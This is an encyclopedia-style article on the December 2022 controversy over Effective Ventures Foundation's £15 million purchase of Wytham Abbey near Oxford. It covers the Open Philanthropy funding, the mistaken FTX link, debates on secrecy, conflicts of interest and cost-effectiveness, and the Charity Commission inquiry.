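# The Wytham Abbey controversy of December 2022

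## The purchase and the money behind it, 2021 to November 2022

Wytham Abbey is a manor house from around 1480 in the village of Wytham, about three miles north-west of central Oxford. In April 2022 a British charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF), bought it for just under £15 million as a venue for conferences and workshops. EVF was one of the main organisations of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good for the money and time spent. The purchase attracted little attention until December 2022, when critics inside and outside the movement asked why people who calculated the cost of saving a life had spent so much on a country house. The crypto exchange FTX had gone bankrupt a few weeks earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and many people wrongly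 assumed that his money had bought the house.

### A movement with a reputation for thrift

Effective altruism developed around 2010, much of it in Oxford, based on the claim that charities differ enormously in how much good they do with a given sum. Its advocates often said that a carefully chosen donation of about $5,000 could save a life, for instance by paying for malaria nets. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, compared programmes with giving cash to very poor people, and in early 2022 it looked for programmes at least eight times as good. Funders call this kind of minimum a funding bar.

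William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, later recalled that in 2013 about a dozen people worked in a poorly lit room in the basement of an estate agent's. Salaries started at £15,000, and lunch every day was cheap baguettes with plain hummus. MacAskill had lent the organisation £7,000, his entire savings, so that it could pay anyone at all. One early donor who visited asked whether the arrangement was legal. Such thrift also signalled that a person was probably sincere, since few people would live on rice and beans and give away a good part of their income just to seem sincere.

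By the early 2020s, much of the movement's money and attention had shifted to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future from threats such as human extinction is a key moral priority. Longtermists worried most about engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Funders could not count the lives this work saved as they could count bed nets, so they relied on indirect measures, such as how many promising people had moved their careers into the field. Critics in philosophy and philanthropy had long objected that effective altruists preferred abstract calculation to addressing structural problems, and according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), these objections grew louder as the movement got richer.

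### The charity and its funders

EVF was the legal home of many projects through fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an existing charity receives money and employs staff for a project that is not a separate legal body. Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) describes about a dozen such projects. They included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the movement's conferences and its public discussion site, the EA Forum, and 80,000 Hours, which gave careers advice. Wytham Abbey became its own project within EVF and was not part of CEA. Most outsiders missed this distinction because the whole charity's legal name was Centre for Effective Altruism until 2022.

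The money for the house came mostly from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supplied most of its funds. Claire Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme for growing the longtermist community, investigated the grant and also sat on EVF's board. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another EVF trustee, drove the project. He and his wife committed a small part of the cost themselves to show that they had something at stake.

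In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, opened the Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* identified Bankman-Fried as the foundation's main funder. EVF's board also had ties to this funder, with one trustee serving as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024) by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales.

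### The funding boom

MacAskill described the scale of the new money in May 2022. Moskovitz and Tuna had potential assets of about $14 billion to give. Bankman-Fried's estimated net worth was $24 billion, and he intended to give away nearly all of it. At a 5 per cent annual return, the movement's funders would have to give about $2 billion a year to keep these fortunes from growing. The FTX Future Fund had announced that it would distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle distribute $1 billion. MacAskill guessed that it would distribute $300 million, perhaps 30 per cent of the movement's giving that year. That would put total giving at about $1 billion, roughly half of the $2 billion needed.

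Zabel later explained that, to her team, work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) had seemed to have a "funding overhang", meaning more money than good projects to spend it on. Open Philanthropy also had few grantmakers for the sums involved, and it wanted to give some influence over spending to outsiders who shared its aims but had different ideas. So it experimented with saying yes by default to proposals that were ready to go, fitted its core priorities and did not need enormous amounts. The £15 million house met the last condition only because her team expected that EVF could resell it, and so estimated the real cost in the low millions.

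This approach makes sense for a funder with plenty of money but little staff time, which loses more by spending another month on checks than by making the occasional poor grant. But it makes each decision depend on a forecast of how much money will arrive later, and in 2021 and 2022 a large part of that forecast depended on the value of one crypto exchange.

EVF grew very quickly. The UK charity's income rose from £18.6 million to £55.7 million in the year to June 2022, although £17 million of the later figure was the abbey grant. Attendance at CEA's main conferences rose by 170 per cent, to 2,843, and at its regional ones by 329 per cent, to 2,055. Wytham Abbey was by far EVF's largest property venture, but the charity also spent £1.5 million on improvements at Lakeside, an accommodation building in Oxford, and kept a small fund for a proposed office in Harvard Square.

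### The spending debate of spring 2022

Members of the movement were arguing about its spending well before the press was. On 12 April 2022, George Rosenfeld (2022) posted *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* on the EA Forum. He thought most of the new spending was probably justified, but his first worry was optics, or how a decision looks to outsiders. People kept asking him whether it was a good use of charitable money to fly him across the Atlantic for a conference, or to send privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend. He now heard such questions more often than the standard philosophical objections, and some came from committed members. Newcomers found it especially confusing to hear that the movement had more money than it could spend well while people were still dying of malaria. He added that even if most funders were careful, it would take only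 one misstep to "attract headlines and stick in people's heads".

Rosenfeld also worried that the money would affect people's judgement. A student who founded a longtermist group could now expect pay, free dinners and flights to conferences, and he doubted that such a student would look hard for flaws in longtermism. He knew of organisers who were unconvinced by longtermism but took it up for the money. He had also heard people discuss, possibly as a joke, pretending to be effective altruists to get a free trip.

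Rosenfeld tentatively suggested that student groups publish rough cost-benefit analyses of their larger expenses, and that funders agree on common policies that took appearances into account. He also wanted members to give more of their own money again, and to remember that each $5,000 spent on a speculative project might have saved a life. The replies were mixed. One commenter who did hiring reported that candidates asked why the pay was not above market rates, if the work mattered so much, more often than they asked why it was so high. Elsewhere on the forum, members feared that easy money would attract people who shared none of the movement's aims and would deceive others to get it.

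MacAskill, who was an EVF trustee, joined the debate in May. He distinguished failure by commission, such as funding wasteful or harmful projects, from failure by omission, where funders are too timid to use the money at all. He thought omission was more likely. In his hypothetical example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 of them achieve nothing. The other finds a project that can absorb $100 million and does 20 per cent more good per dollar than the funder's next-best use of the money. That gain is worth $20 million and the grants cost $10 million, so they are worthwhile despite the 99 failures. This holds only if the funder has another $100 million to spend.

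MacAskill was cautious about extravagance. He counted a bad reputation among the leading existential risks to the community, and wrote that luxurious aesthetics were generally "not a good look", above all on university campuses. He attributed most of the bad cases to carelessness, and urged people to treat spending with moral seriousness and to consider what they showed others as well as what they did. He gave Bankman-Fried, who drove a Toyota Corolla, as a good example. In a footnote, he mentioned an organisation that drew complaints for holding a conference at a very grand venue, even though the venue belonged to a charitable foundation and was a comparatively cheap option.

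Neither man's post mentioned Wytham Abbey. EVF had owned it since 1 April.

### The purchase

The estate agent Savills put the house on the market in 2021 at £15 million, as reported in Civil Society's *£15m Oxford property purchase not funded by failed crypto platform, says charity* (2023). It came with 25 acres of gardens and parkland and access to the surrounding 2,500-acre Wytham estate. EVF told the magazine that its purchase covered less than 1 per cent of the estate's land. The University of Oxford owns the well-known woods next door.

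According to Zabel, Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, though its website dated the award to December. The sale completed on 1 April 2022, and Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF) recorded the house in its accounts at £14,976,340. Open Philanthropy put its total support at £17.3 million (about $23.2 million), in two grants that covered renovation and operation as well as the purchase. It committed to examining with EVF whether the venue was worth the money. If other approaches proved more cost-effective, EVF could sell the house and use the proceeds for its own running costs.

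According to EVF's accounts, the charity received £17 million into a restricted fund, which it could spend only on the purpose the donor had specified. The trustees therefore could not have spent this grant on malaria nets. Only Open Philanthropy could have made that choice, before it made the grant. By the end of June 2022, EVF had used the fund to pay for the house and had spent a further £373,023 from it, leaving about £1.65 million. It had also appointed a managing director, hired a property manager and hosted seven groups as a trial.

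EVF did not formally announce the purchase, and the forum user nikos (2023) later criticised it for this in *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*. The only prominent mention before the controversy was in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's long profile of MacAskill, published in the New Yorker in August 2022. Lewis-Kraus briefly cited the abbey as a sign that the movement was reinvesting more and more of its money in its own community. He dated the purchase to 2021, a year too early. Many members seem to have missed the passage, since nikos had the impression that the news still surprised them in December.

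### The collapse of FTX

The staff of the Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX and a number of its affiliates filed for bankruptcy the next day. In an open letter, the staff wrote that they were "devastated" that many grants already promised would probably go unpaid (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded the grants (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

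None of the money for Wytham Abbey came from FTX. Open Philanthropy had committed its grant about three months before the Future Fund opened, and EVF told Civil Society that neither FTX nor any person or organisation affiliated with it had contributed to the purchase. But EVF had taken FTX money for other work. In the financial year of the purchase, the FTX Foundation gave the UK charity £1,478,708, about a tenth of what the house cost. When the exchange failed, EVF was holding £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the Charity Commission. Open Philanthropy had not yet published a page about the abbey grant, so outsiders who knew of EVF's links to Bankman-Fried could not easily tell who had paid for the house.

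FTX influenced the decision indirectly. Zabel said money had looked so plentiful when her team agreed to the grant partly because of the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy's own resources. After the crash, she did not know whether the team would agree to it again. MacAskill had also used FTX to argue for spending on the community. He had estimated that about $200 million of such spending had brought in more than $30 billion for good causes, a return of 150 to 1, and most of the $30 billion was Bankman-Fried's fortune. He thought the return looked very good even without FTX, but the crash had removed the most striking evidence for it. People could also no longer cite Bankman-Fried's Corolla as proof of moral seriousness. Open Philanthropy had treated the house as a sensible use of surplus money, and defenders of the purchase now had to justify it to people whose promised grants had just disappeared.

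## How the purchase became a public row in December 2022

On 4 December 2022 Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of longtermism, tweeted about the purchase. Another Twitter user soon posted the old sale listing, with its price of £15 million. Jeroen Willems, a member of the effective altruism movement, saw the tweets the next morning. He had skimmed the New Yorker's mention of the house in August without taking it in, and was now "shocked, angry and upset at first". He disliked Torres's writing, which he thought often misrepresented the movement, but he considered this a fair point. A day later he posted "Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey?" on the EA Forum, asking for the cost-effectiveness calculation and why nobody had announced such a large expense.

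Willems later added a note to his post saying that he had written it quickly and judged too soon, that he regretted not contacting EVF first, and that he no longer had a strong opinion on the purchase. But by then "EA bought a castle" had become a joke on Twitter. In *Thoughts on Wytham Abbey*, an essay for the group Effective Altruism for Christians, Vesa Hautala wrote that he found some of the jokes quite funny, that some outsiders quickly cited the house as proof that the movement was a scam, and that members were divided. One forum user complained that critical tweets were getting thousands of likes while the most popular supportive ones got only hundreds.

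The row took place mainly on Twitter and the EA Forum, and newspapers and magazines seem to have played little part that month. Civil Society, which covers the charity sector, published its report on 22 February 2023, eleven weeks after Torres's tweet, and took much of its material from the forum. The New Yorker profile had mentioned the house in August without causing a row. It gave no price, and FTX was still solvent then as far as the public knew. The Daily Beast's *Charity Boosted by Sam Bankman-Fried Tries to Offload $20M Mansion* later dated the first attention to late 2022 but gave the profile as its starting point.

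### What people got wrong

The most damaging claim was that FTX had paid for the house. Shakeel Hashim, CEA's head of communications, denied this in a separate forum thread, where a commenter had asked whether the house could be seized if it had been bought with money from fraud. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the trustee behind the project, repeated the denial in his answer to Willems. Both men said the money came from a grant made for the purpose, but neither named the donor. One reader asked Cotton-Barratt who it was, and another took his silence as a refusal to say. A third asked whether a billionaire had kept the right to live there between conferences. Claire Zabel then wrote that Open Philanthropy had provided most of the money. Its grant page was online by 22 February, when Civil Society quoted from it.

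A forum user called Tony Sinclair was still suspicious. Before the sale of the house completed, the Future Fund had given CEA about $14 million and other EVF projects millions more. Two EVF trustees, William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, were on the Future Fund's team. Sinclair argued that buying a stately home is much less risky for people who know that a rich friend will cover the cost. The hope of more money from Bankman-Fried could certainly have made the trustees bolder, but Open Philanthropy's grants paid for the purchase, renovation and operation of the house, which left no cost for him to cover. The remaining support for Sinclair's argument is Zabel's admission that the Future Fund was one reason money had looked so plentiful. The house is still associated with FTX. Civil Society News' *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) ran under that headline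 even though it described the purchase money as "non-crypto support".

Some people also believed that EVF had bought a 2,500-acre estate, probably because Savills had advertised access to one. Hashim corrected this too, saying that EVF had bought less than 1 per cent of that land, but Willems wrongly took this as a sign that EVF had perhaps not paid £15 million. EVF had paid within £25,000 of the asking price for the house and its grounds.

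Wytham Abbey is a manor house, not a castle. It was known as Wytham House until about 1850. An earl's architect remodelled it in a Gothic style in 1809 and 1810, which may help to explain why people jokingly called it a castle. One forum member asked others to stop spreading the word "castle". The correction was accurate, but it did little to answer people who objected to the price.

### Who made the decision

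Whether CEA bought the house depends on whether "CEA" means the conference team or the whole charity, which had recently renamed itself EVF. Cotton-Barratt said that none of the conference team's staff had made the decision. He had developed the idea, raised the money and asked his fellow trustees for fiscal sponsorship.

By his account, EVF first agreed to host the project, which would probably have gone ahead through another organisation if the trustees had refused. It then decided to buy the house with money it had accepted for that purpose. By then, he wrote, "it would have been wild to decide anything else". He blamed the organisation, not its readers, for the confusion about names.

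Some members thought critics should direct their complaints to Cotton-Barratt and his funder. In their view, a fiscal sponsor provides legal and administrative support, and small projects would suffer if it second-guessed all their choices. Others thought this understated EVF's responsibility. Its trustees had approved the project, and the charity owned the building and was to employ the staff. CEA had no separate legal existence, so even a gift earmarked for CEA was legally a gift to EVF. The charity had also barely begun using the name EVF. CEA's team page called the whole charity "CEA" until 30 November, four days before Torres's tweet.

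The claim that "CEA bought a manor house" was true of the legal entity in April 2022, but it misled anyone who took "CEA" to mean the conference team. This mattered to CEA's donors, who might reasonably have thought their money had gone into the building. Which part of EVF had bought it made little difference to people who objected to the movement spending £15 million on a country house at all.

Cotton-Barratt's point about the donor explains why EVF bought the house, but not why it kept it. One commenter noticed that he described the money as committed to the building but also called the building an asset that EVF retained. If EVF could sell the house and spend the proceeds on something else, keeping it was also a choice. The terms of the grant did allow a sale.

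### The charge of secrecy

When Torres tweeted, EVF had owned the house for eight months without announcing it, and Open Philanthropy had not published the grant. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was not a fan of creating hype. He said he had meant to post about the venue once outside groups could apply to use it, and that it had felt "a bit gauche" to do so earlier. Zabel, who was not responsible for publishing grants, said that Open Philanthropy usually aimed to publish them within three months of the first payment, but that it had a backlog of older grants, including this one. Sinclair asked why Open Philanthropy had not prioritized this one when it had become so divisive.

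EVF does not seem to have hidden the purchase deliberately. A New Yorker writer knew about it, and one commenter who had never worked for CEA had discussed the plan with a couple of people months beforehand, though without learning the price. But only members with the right contacts could find out about the house.

Critics were more concerned that the charity hadn't published its reasons than that it hadn't announced the purchase. Civil Society quoted a forum user who argued that growing charities commonly become more self-serving in their spending, often without anyone intending it. Perhaps outsiders should expect this unless they see evidence against it. A fancy building is easy to rationalise, so outsiders can't tell whether a charity that buys one decided well unless it publishes its reasons. In January 2023 nikos added that publishing the calculations could have ended a long and futile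 argument if they were sound, and that people needed to see them if they were not.

Willems turned his complaint into a proposal. He wanted effective altruist organisations to publicly explain all spending above some threshold, and he thought the case was strongest for EVF and CEA because they represented the movement. He did not want a binding rule or a community vote on each expense. He expected writing down the reasons to make organisations think more carefully and let other people spot mistakes. A public explanation would also have given him something to link to when critics asked about the house. He accepted that the case was weaker when one or two rich donors supplied the money than when many small donors did. Zabel's comment appeared when he had almost finished writing, and he conceded that the backlog made the silence much more understandable.

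Other members objected that disclosure takes up staff time, and one commenter warned against overreacting to an unusual event with the benefit of hindsight. Some people had suggested quarterly reports, but these would have explained the purchase only after EVF had made it. Another commenter guessed that a public explanation would have satisfied perhaps 10 per cent of the people who liked Torres's tweet, and that it might have given critics more to mock. Jan Kulveit, whose organisation sponsored a similar venue near Prague, defended the lack of fanfare in the comments under nikos's post. He thought a splashy announcement before FTX collapsed would have done more damage to the movement's image. He also thought it unreasonable to expect a charity to discuss property purchases before making them, or to publish semi-formal estimates of their impact. Earlier in the exchange, nikos had told him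 that people were arguing about the process partly because they did not have the numbers.

Kulveit's objections work well against public consultation and publicity campaigns, but are much weaker against a short notice on a website. In April 2022 EVF could have posted the price, the funder and the date of the commitment in an afternoon. This would not have persuaded people who thought the house extravagant, but it would have made the FTX rumour easy to refute.

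### Zabel on both sides of the grant

Zabel's explanation settled where the money came from, but it also drew attention to her two roles. She had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy while sitting on the board of the charity that received it. A commenter, Jack, who had worked in charities for 12 years, was "astounded". He had submitted at least 200 bids and won money from at least 50 funders, but had never seen a funder put someone on a charity's board and then have that person assess the charity's applications. He thought Open Philanthropy could easily have avoided the problem by asking one of Zabel's colleagues to assess the grant.

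Another commenter, Jason, agreed that there was a conflict of interest but thought it a fairly mild one that Open Philanthropy could properly waive. He argued that Zabel's duty as a grant investigator was to give unbiased advice to her employer and the donor behind it, so it was up to them to decide whether her inside knowledge of EVF was worth the risk of bias. Jack replied that any organisation can declare a conflict acceptable, but that doing so does not make it acceptable. If his own charity had paid his wife $300,000 for services over three years, he doubted that its auditors would accept that the board had waived the conflict.

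Jason then explained why he thought the waiver was reasonable. Zabel gained nothing personally from the grant, and other people at Open Philanthropy had presumably approved it. He also described her as more or less Open Philanthropy's representative on EVF's board. If she was there to learn things that would help Open Philanthropy judge EVF's proposals, keeping her away from those proposals would defeat the purpose. Open Philanthropy also did not raise its money from the public, so it had no small donors whose consent it needed but could not practically get.

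Jack had not known that Zabel joined the board at Open Philanthropy's request, and he asked where Jason had learned this. Much of Jason's argument depends on this claim. If she had joined for her own reasons, Open Philanthropy would have had little to lose by giving the grant to someone else. Jack accepted that she had acted in good faith but remained uncomfortable with one person being on both sides of a transaction worth more than £10 million. He saw it as part of a pattern in which the movement's leaders acknowledged conflicts and then relied on everyone's good intentions. He argued that such conflicts can lead to worse decisions and make a movement look prone to self-dealing, even when nobody misbehaves.

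Jack has the stronger case on appearances, because a second investigator could have consulted Zabel and still made the recommendation independently. This would have been somewhat less convenient for Open Philanthropy, but the grant was likely to be contentious anyway. Jason's waiver also covers only Zabel's duties to Open Philanthropy. As a trustee she had separate duties to EVF, and so did Cotton-Barratt, who was asking his own board to sponsor his project. EVF needed a sound way to handle such overlapping roles, and the Charity Commission later found that its procedures had been weak.

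### The Charity Commission inquiry

The Commission opened a statutory inquiry into EVF on 19 December 2022, two weeks after the row began. The bankruptcy of the exchange FTX prompted the inquiry, not the purchase of the house. EVF had reported the bankruptcy to the Commission as a serious incident on 19 November. The Commission asked for more information, and the trustees replied on 2 December, two days before Torres's tweet. The inquiry examined whether EVF's assets were at risk and how its trustees managed conflicts of interest and relations with funders. EVF's forum post, *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, warned that the scope could grow. The scope grew in February 2023, when the trustees reported a historic safeguarding incident involving a former trustee. The Commission's final report, published on 22 May 2024, does not mention Wytham Abbey.

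The Charity Commission found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed. They had set aside the money EVF still held from FTX and its affiliates, and had obtained a defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects people who report a suspicion that money they hold comes from crime. EVF later took independent legal advice and returned $4,246,503 under a settlement. The Commission had no part in that agreement.

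The Charity Commission's findings on governance were more critical. Two trustees had links to the FTX Foundation, FTX's charitable arm, and it was not always clear whether they were acting for the foundation or for EVF. Both resigned during the inquiry. EVF had given trustees and staff no formal training or guidance on recognising and handling conflicts of interest, and it did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, six months after it bought the house. The Commission concluded that this had exposed the charity to risk, although it found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money. It also found that EVF had not followed its financial policies, or reviewed them regularly, as its income grew, and that it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The trustees therefore took on a £15 million building, with one trustee proposing it and another investigating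 the grant, before EVF had proper procedures for conflicts of interest, though these findings do not show that they handled the grant badly.

The Charity Commission (2024) said in its press release that it had found no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees, and that EVF had since strengthened its conflict-of-interest policies and financial controls. Effective Ventures (2024) announced the same day that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing", a fair summary of the finding on the trustees' conduct. It also welcomed the conclusion that it had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". The regulator was referring to "weaknesses within the charity and its governance", but EVF left those words out of the quotation.

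## Whether the purchase was extravagant, and whether appearances should have counted

Owen Cotton-Barratt wanted a conference house because of workshops he had attended as a researcher. The best ones during his doctorate were at Oberwolfach, a German government-funded mathematics research centre. He later went to a very productive workshop on measuring the global burden of disease at the Brocher Foundation. Guests there and at Oberwolfach explored new ideas instead of showing off results, and left the logistics to the venue. He hoped to offer the same to people asking what is most important to do in the world.

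He argued that the main benefit of the house would be good workshops that would not otherwise take place. For events that would happen anyway, he calculated that it would be somewhere between "moderately money-saving" and "mildly money-spending" compared with renting venues, depending on how much people used it. He thought he could only find out how much they would use it by trying. He also considered the experiment much cheaper than it looked, since EVF would still own a building it could sell.

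Claire Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy judged grants more narrowly, by how many promising people they would lead, per dollar, into careers in the funder's longtermist areas. The team had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, and many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them, especially events where newcomers met experienced people. This is reasonable evidence that events matter, although the survey would miss people who went to an event and then lost interest. It also can't show whether a funder should buy a venue or rent one.

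Zabel relied on her experience of events. Open Philanthropy supported projects that ran dozens of them a year, mostly in Britain and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the number was growing fast. Good venues booked up far in advance. Some venues had faults that organisers discovered only after guests arrived, and a few groups had to move mid-event. Renting a venue near one of the movement's main hubs often cost $30,000 to $100,000. Cheaper venues further away took up more staff time and attracted fewer busy professionals.

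Zabel also listed her doubts. Cotton-Barratt was driving the project but did not want to run the venue himself. Refurbishment and maintenance might take far more time and money than he forecast. She wondered whether the process was moving too quickly, whether a better property might come up, and whether anyone had thought carefully enough about which events the house would host. Her doubts covered most of what critics would later ask, but the team was saying yes by default to proposals like this one.

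### Three country houses

Cotton-Barratt's group looked at many properties online and visited the three they found for sale with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford. All three were country houses, which English owners often turn into event venues. One cost about £6 million (about £300 a square foot), and another cost about £9 million (£450 a square foot) after competitive bidding. These two each had roughly 20,000 square feet and one large room for perhaps 40 people, which would have had to serve for both meals and sessions. The third, Wytham Abbey, cost about £555 a square foot. It had about 27,000 square feet, several common rooms that could each hold more than 40 people, and better transport links.

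The cheaper houses needed repairs that would have cost millions and probably taken years. Cotton-Barratt doubted that EVF could recover this money in a sale, because a later buyer might not want the same changes. By contrast, the extra money spent on a more expensive house can be recovered if the house keeps its value. This is a sensible argument for buying the most expensive house, but only if the buyer is fairly sure of the resale price. Otherwise, Wytham Abbey was the cheaper choice only if repairs to the £6 million house would have cost more than about £9 million.

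Wytham Abbey needed work too. The writer gwern spent two or three days there at an AI workshop in spring 2023, and described it in a comment under nikos's post as "a big, empty, cold, stone box". Several wings were closed or out of use, most of the gardens were abandoned, and gwern rated the comfort at about the level of a student hostel. The turreted building in the widely shared photograph was the neighbouring church. Gwern's account is good evidence that guests were not living in luxury. But gwern also said the house needed extensive repair and remodelling, a year after EVF had paid extra partly to avoid such work. After the purchase, only about £2.3 million of Open Philanthropy's grants remained for this work and for running the house.

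Some critics thought EVF should have looked further from Oxford. A forum user called moonjurassic would have taken any house of the same size within 30 kilometres of the city that was half as expensive and half as luxurious. Another suggested Luton, Milton Keynes or Stevenage, where a plain concrete building would cost a fraction of the price. Cotton-Barratt had found that prices did not fall much until the journey from Oxford and London was much longer. A commenter with experience of a venue two hours from Berkeley said organisers used it only for four- or five-day events, and that the distance made it hard for researchers to drop in as guests. The case for Wytham Abbey over a concrete building in Milton Keynes depends largely on how much those visits are worth.

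Whether the purchase was extravagant also depends on whether beauty helps people think. Geoffrey Miller, an academic who had been to about 70 conferences, believed that attractive old venues made people take ideas more seriously and drew busier, more talented guests. He suspected that meeting in a building from 1480 might even encourage people to think across centuries. One reader said this looked like motivated reasoning, and another said that every "warm and fuzzy but low value charity" defends itself the same way. A plain venue, moonjurassic argued, would put off people who came for the perks. MIT's Building 20 was shabby but famous for its breakthroughs. Both sides offered only anecdotes, although the movement asks other charities for evidence.

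### Whether it was worth £15 million

The forum user Arepo found Cotton-Barratt's explanation reasonable but complained that Cotton-Barratt could have written nearly the same thing if the house had cost £1.5 million or £150 million. Another user, Larks, replied that a venue at a hundredth of the price would have been an amazing deal, and one at ten times the price would have been a rip-off. Miller added that new university buildings in America cost about $800 a square foot. At that rate, a building the size of Wytham Abbey would cost $21.6 million, so the price was not excessive. These replies show that EVF probably paid a fair price for a large house, but they don't answer Arepo's question of whether EVF needed one.

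A researcher posting as Closed Limelike Curves proposed investing £15 million in the stock market instead, where it might return £1 million a year, enough to employ five researchers permanently. The commenter was sure they would produce more than any number of conferences. Ben Millwood answered that money does not always turn into researchers, because somebody has to find and supervise them, and he did not think salaries were the bottleneck. His answer fits Zabel's account of a field with more money than good projects, but it is weaker for a funder that could also have paid for malaria nets or kept the money for later.

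Another reader thought Open Philanthropy should have asked whether the purchase would do the most good, rather than whether it would do some good. Jan Kulveit, who had run events in Oxford, thought it a mistake to fund only the option with the highest estimated value, because nobody can estimate value precisely and the best options often cannot absorb more money. He wrote that paying an outstanding AI safety researcher is an excellent use of funds, but doubling the researcher's pay will not double their output. He considered venues a plausible next choice, with little direct downside.

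The same figure of £1 million a year allows a rough comparison between buying and renting. Zabel's rents of $30,000 to $100,000 came to about £25,000 to £82,000 at the December 2022 exchange rate. To make up for the lost investment return, the house had to replace about 12 rentals a year if a typical one cost £82,000, or 40 if it cost £25,000. Small student events, which Zabel put at about $10,000 each, could never have justified the purchase, since EVF would have needed more than 120 a year.

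Staff and upkeep were additional costs. Several commenters asked about heating, maintenance and the rules for altering a Grade I listed building, the most strictly protected kind in England, but got no figures. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone was turning a Berkeley hotel of about 21,000 square feet into a similar venue, expected utilities and upkeep there to cost around $500,000 a year. A similar bill at Wytham would have raised the required number of events to between 17 and 57.

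It was unclear whether EVF could have filled the house that often. Habryka said that a smaller house his group rented near Berkeley was in use about 75 per cent of the time. One commenter doubted that Britain had 50 suitable events a year and thought the number was closer to 30. The purchase looks defensible on cost alone at the top of Zabel's range of rents, but at the bottom EVF would have needed to hold more than one event there every week to justify it.

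Other people's estimates gave mixed results. Haydn Belfield calculated that 50 events a year at £60,000 each would cost £3 million, so the house would pay for itself in five years. But he assumed 100 guests per event, far too many for a house that EVF chose because it had rooms for 40, and his rents included cleaning and staff, which an owner also has to pay for. On the other hand, a commenter reminded him that EVF would still have the house after the five years. Kulveit used an Oxford college's price list to estimate about £4,500 a day for 30 people, including meals and lecture rooms. At that rate, the house would have had to be full for about 222 days a year to match the £1 million.

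All these calculations leave out the workshops that would not otherwise have happened, which were Cotton-Barratt's main reason for buying. An extra workshop saves no rent, so its value depends on the ideas or careers that result from it. A half-empty house could still have been a good purchase if a few of its workshops mattered enough. But that claim is much harder to check than a saving on hotel bills, and it was the one critics most wanted to see EVF's numbers for.

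### What the house would fetch

The break-even figures also depend on the house keeping its value. Zabel's team put the real cost in the low millions of dollars, and Habryka guessed that EVF would lose $1 million to $3 million on a resale. Spread over five years, a loss of £2 million would add £400,000 a year to the cost, equivalent to between 5 and 16 rented events. One defender of the purchase expected EVF to get at least half its money back even in the worst market. But losing half would add £1.5 million a year, or 18 to 60 events, which would more than double the number needed to break even. EVF eventually sold the house for about £6 million, 40 per cent of what it had paid.

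Nobody could have known that price in December 2022, but some people pointed out the risk. According to moonjurassic, luxurious properties are harder to sell than ordinary ones, and buying one put a lot of the charity's wealth into a single asset. Another user, Robert Jones, noted that the price of such an unusual house would depend on which buyers happened to be looking at the time. Zabel had not ruled out a loss, but thought EVF was unlikely to lose most of the money.

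Jones had a more basic objection to the low estimate. Open Philanthropy did not own the house, so he thought it should count the grant as a full £15 million, whatever EVF could sell the building for. If the venue was a great success, EVF would keep it forever and nobody would recover the money. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that EVF would probably spend the proceeds of a sale on work that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy would lose the full £15 million only if the two organisations fell out. Nanda supposed a 10 per cent chance of that, so he added 90 per cent of the resale loss to 10 per cent of £15 million. With a resale loss of £2 million, the expected cost is £3.3 million.

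Guy Raveh objected that the 10 per cent probability was arbitrary, and that EVF's governance problems could just as easily justify 80 per cent. On the same assumptions, that would raise the expected cost to £12.4 million. Nanda answered that any decision to make the grant implies some probability, and that it is better to state it. He was right that Open Philanthropy had to guess, but Jones had found a weakness in treating the resale value as a refund, since recovering the money depended on both the property market and the charity.

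### Whether to care how it looked

Cotton-Barratt had been "a little nervous" about how the purchase would look. He thought people should worry more about whether a decision was good than about whether it looked good, and he was happy to defend this one. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI, strongly agreed. MIRI had spent a year searching tens of thousands of American properties for a suitable site before giving up, so he found it easy to believe that a good venue was worth a high price. He also thought effective altruists already worried far too much about their image. He argued that outsiders feel manipulated when they notice people choosing actions for how they will look, which is especially damaging for a movement that promises to do good instead of signalling it. He advised members to be honest, brave and fair, and let their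 reputation follow.

A user called Grayden replied that a bad reputation has consequences, so anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to count it. He asked readers to imagine that the bad press made one billionaire 0.1 per cent less likely to get involved. If that person would have given £1 billion, the expected loss would be £1 million, ten times the £100,000 a year that Grayden thought the venue might save.

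Nanda did not dispute the principle but distrusted the calculation. He argued that some billionaires might prefer a movement that ignores its image, and that a 0.1 per cent chance of attracting one would cancel the loss. He also thought that because people want to be liked, they notice how a bold decision might cause offence and overlook what they lose by being timid. Grayden accepted that the effect could be good or bad but thought it negligent for a charity that promotes effective altruism not to consider it. The two men eventually agreed that their views were close. They differed mainly on how well anyone can forecast effects on reputation. Nanda's doubts are a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not to leave reputation out of the decision.

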